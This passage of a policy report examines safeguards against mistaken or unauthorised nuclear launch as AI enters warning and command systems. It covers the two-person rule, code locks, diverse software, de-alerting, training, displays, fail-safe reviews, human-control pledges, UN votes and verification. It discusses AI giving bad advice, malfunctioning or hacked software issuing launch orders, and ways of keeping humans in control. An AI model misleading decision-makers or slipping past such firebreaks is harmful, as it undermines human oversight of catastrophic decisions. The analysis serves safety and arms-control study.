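| Training with machine failures | Reduces it | Helps crews recognise faults | Helps if the deception resembles a fault they have practised |
| Displays with raw data and uncertainty | Reduce it if people look | Expose processing errors | Help only if the raw data arrive by a separate route |

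### Two people and a code

The two-person rule forbids anyone from acting alone in a critical step involving a nuclear weapon. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, crews in two of the five centres that share a group of missiles must do this before the missiles fire.

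The two-person rule does much less against a false warning, because launch officers check whether an order is genuine, not whether the attack behind it is real. The American president has to judge whether the attack is real, but can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In a warning centre, two officers who look at the same screen may make the same mistake, as Skitka's pairs of students did. The rule would be more useful there if the second officer had separate data and both officers gave their judgements before talking to each other.

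Code locks, or permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops had access to many of the weapons. A thief or a disloyal crew without the code cannot use the weapon, and a short circuit is very unlikely to produce the right digits. But the lock does not stop a valid order given by mistake, and an automated launcher would have to hold valid codes itself.

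Locks also slow retaliation, which gives their users a reason to bypass them. Bruce Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### Different software for the same job

Engineers can have several teams write separate programs for the same task and act only when the programs agree. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers do, by having 27 students independently write a program from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to fire an interceptor at a missile.

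Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Some cases were harder than others, and several programmers got the same ones wrong.

Machine-learning systems have a similar problem. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models. In one large data set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Warning systems from different companies might also fail together if they were trained on the same simulated attacks.

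Running several different programs for the same task makes hacking harder, since an intruder has to find a flaw in each one. Much of that protection disappears if the programs share an operating system, a supplier or a stream of sensor data. But the extra programs may increase over-trust, because an officer who sees three of them agree has less reason to look at the radar.

### More time to decide

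A state can gain time by dropping its plans to launch on warning or by making its weapons physically slower to fire, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert in September 1991, so their crews no longer sit ready to start their engines as they did in June 1980.

In Barrett's model, allowing more time leaves fewer false alarms unresolved. If false alarms take an average of three minutes to resolve, the share still unresolved falls from 4 per cent after ten minutes to about 1 in 22,000 after 30. The real improvement would be smaller, because some faults last much longer than the model assumes. The loss of contact with 50 missiles at Warren, for example, lasted most of an hour.

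Having more time does not ensure that people use it well. For example, evidence that the site in Minab had become a school was available for years. Faster software can also encourage leaders to decide sooner, a danger that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto raised in November 2026, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026).

The main objection to lower alert levels is that in a crisis, two countries that had stored their warheads might each rush to reinstall them for fear of being second. Each would see the other's preparations as a threat. This danger is smaller for a country with submarines at sea, because it can still retaliate while its land-based missiles are off alert.

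Physical separation is the only safeguard here that also works against an automated launcher, because neither faulty nor hacked software can fire a warhead that is in a storeroom. For the same reason, a state that wants guaranteed retaliation is unlikely to accept separation.

### Training crews to expect failures

People are bad at finding things they almost never see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Early-warning officers look for real attacks and for faults that imitate them, and both are far rarer.

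Airports test screeners by having software insert pictures of weapons into the scans of real bags. Screeners find out immediately whether they caught the fake weapons, and supervisors learn who is missing them. A nuclear warning centre could insert fake attacks and simulated sensor faults in the same way, but doing so on live equipment would risk another alert like that of November 1979. Crews therefore need a separate simulator, where they know the attack is not real.

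In the simulated crisis with North Korea, people rarely followed the AI's bad advice after seeing it fail once. Training that shows only failures could teach officers to ignore every warning, so exercises should also include scenarios in which the attack is real, and count how often officers believe false warnings and dismiss real ones. This training mainly addresses over-trust. It helps against hacking only as far as the trainers can imagine what an intruder would do.

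### Displays that show raw data and uncertainty

A display that shows only "attack: high confidence" gives an officer nothing to check. In a 2006 experiment, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flight instructors fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who could see how the aid's confidence level was changing stalled less often than the others and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

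That result depends on the confidence score falling when the machine is likely to be wrong. Scores from machine-learning software do not always fall in those cases, and a high score for a wrong answer would make over-trust worse.

Raw data do not have this weakness, and in 1979 and 1980 the direct lines from the sensors gave officers a reason to disbelieve their screens. But someone must be able to interpret the data in the time available. The data also need a separate route to the screen, because an intruder who controls the only route can replace the data, as Stuxnet's creators did with the readings at Natanz.

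### Fail-safe reviews

NTI describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. These reviews can examine automation bias, technical malfunction and hacking together, which an engineer testing one component cannot do.

The United States held its first such review between 1990 and 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Afterwards, the Navy gave its missile submarines a device that requires a code from outside the boat before the crew can launch.

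In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the command network and the early-warning system. The Pentagon has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the reviewers examined AI.

In September 2026 NTI called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It argued that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also said that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand AI.

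A review can find a weakness only if the reviewers have access to the whole system, and it reduces the risk only if officials act on what it finds. Pentagon programme offices have often been slow to do so. Software also changes between reviews, and a finding that the old version was safe may not hold for the new one. Secret reviews may protect the country that conducts them, but they do little to reassure its rivals.

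### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements about human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea.

| Who and when | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
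| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political commitment |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Law, but only a declaration of policy |
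| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Political statement |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both when the president is informed and when the order is carried out | National policy |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National policy |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle. China added in a November 2025 white paper that relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

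The American, British and French commitment is the broadest because it includes "informing" a decision, so a person must have some part in producing the warning and the advice as well as in giving the order. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the sentence comes from the 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review, whose drafters wanted to address AI and put the sentence in a paragraph about unintended escalation. The review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The May 2026 version omits the words "all actions critical to". This may be only editing, but it makes the text less clear about whether every critical step needs a person.

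The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect the missiles, analyse the attack and recommend a response, and a president who simply agreed would still satisfy the wording. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) overstates the agreement when it says the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

Russia's statement might even be compatible with Perimeter, since leaders switch the system on and officers in a bunker appear to take the last step. Moscow has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. The objection has some merit, since governments have done little to define these terms, but it also leaves Russia free to decide what counts as control.

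The American law covers how the president's decisions are carried out, but not the information behind them. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise human action, but attached no penalty or spending ban. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in 2023, would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

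### The votes at the United Nations

On 6 November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record).

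The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) names automation bias, malfunction and intrusion as possible causes of accidental nuclear use. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even when they make demands.

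*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that all the nuclear weapon states voted against the resolution or abstained. The United States voted no even though its own policy requires a human in the loop. On the same day in November, it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it feared could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The votes suggest that governments willing to promise human control are much less willing to let others supervise it, though they do not establish that the nuclear powers want automated launch.

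Diplomacy continued in 2026 but produced no binding result. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that governments held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June, the first under UN auspices. The UN General Assembly had also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the session that opened in September. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

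### Is a human in the loop enough?

Supporters of the pledge can point to the false warnings of the Cold War, which people dismissed but a simple automatic launcher might have acted on. The rule is also easy to understand and forbids the most dangerous arrangement. Chatham House wants every nuclear-armed state to adopt it, if necessary through separate national statements. The Arms Control Association calls the existing commitments "meaningful first steps".

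Critics reply that a person can be present without controlling much. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a specialist on technology and security, argue that current AI could trigger a nuclear war without launching anything itself. They say it could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation, or overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. In each case a human would still make the decision. In a talk, *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin asked what "in the loop" means and raised the question of how the president is informed.

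Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who defend human oversight have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov had inside knowledge of the warning system and his own reasons to doubt it. Keating contrasts his case with the false intelligence report of spring 2026, when American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship. Humans were also in the loop then, but they stopped the operation only at a late stage.

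Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. His *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Strategic Command's work includes conventional operations, so the remark does not show that AI advises anyone on nuclear launch. But a pledge that covers only the final decision would permit the use of AI he describes.

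The simple model of mistaken launches can test the claim. In the earlier example, the risk over 30 years was 53 per cent with no human and below 0.1 per cent with a person who approves 1 in 1,000 confirmed false warnings. With a person who approves nine in ten, it is 49 per cent. None of the pledges would distinguish between the careful person and the compliant one.

Keeping a human in the loop is therefore not enough, but the pledge to do so still has value. Even a hesitant officer with poor information can prevent a launch, which nobody can do once a fully automatic system is running. The pledge does not reduce the number of false warnings or keep intruders out. Singer doubts that autocrats would hand the launch decision to a machine in any case. If so, they give up little by promising not to, and better information for the people making the decision would help more.

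### Can anyone verify the software?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it very hard to check how a state makes its launch decisions. Governments are unlikely to share the software, and even with full access, inspectors could not be sure that the program they examined was the one in use. They could confirm that two copies are identical by comparing digital fingerprints, short numbers calculated from a program's code, but this would not rule out another program on a hidden computer or one installed after they leave.

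The same product may also be legal or illegal depending on a setting. In the launch system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode during a crisis, and peacetime inspectors would not be able to predict that change.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk by imposing limits on themselves. This is fairly realistic, because a state that might start a nuclear war by mistake has good reason to avoid automated launch whatever its rivals do. The argument is weaker for a state that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike, or one that benefits from the fear of an accident.

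A government's motive for having a launcher also affects how easily others could detect a broken promise. A government using it for blackmail has to tell people about it, but one that wants to reassure its own leaders can keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

Hardware is somewhat easier to check than code. Inspectors could in principle confirm that warheads are in storage, or that a missile cannot fire until someone in the launch centre moves a mechanical switch. No nuclear power has agreed to such inspections of its launch controls, which are among its best-kept secrets.

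### Making human control operational

Governments have not agreed on what human control requires. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about national positions or the meaning of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". SIPRI's earlier paper, *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), proposes that states decide exactly how much control they need and set clear red lines.

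*Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026, before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, experts urged the United States and China to adopt a shared framework. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to effective human control. Kimball also proposes ending plans for prompt retaliation and holding technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

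A firebreak between the analysis software and the launch equipment would stop a malfunctioning or hacked program from sending a launch order, but a person could still send one because they believed the program's output. Giving up prompt retaliation would help prevent that, because officers and leaders would have time to find out whether the program was wrong.

An operational standard could also require that the person in the loop have a source of information that does not pass through the same software, enough time to consult it, and a procedure for refusing. The American checklists of June 1980 had no step for an officer who did not trust the system, though requiring such a step would take little effort.

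States could then test how reliably the person catches false warnings. If officers in a simulator caught all of 29 planted false warnings, commanders could be 95 per cent confident that such officers miss fewer than 1 in 10. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100, the officers would have to catch all of 299. A large force could run that many tests within months, whereas proving an automated launcher safe enough could take tens of thousands of years. The figures hold only if the planted warnings resemble those that will occur, and if officers behave in a crisis as they do in an exercise.
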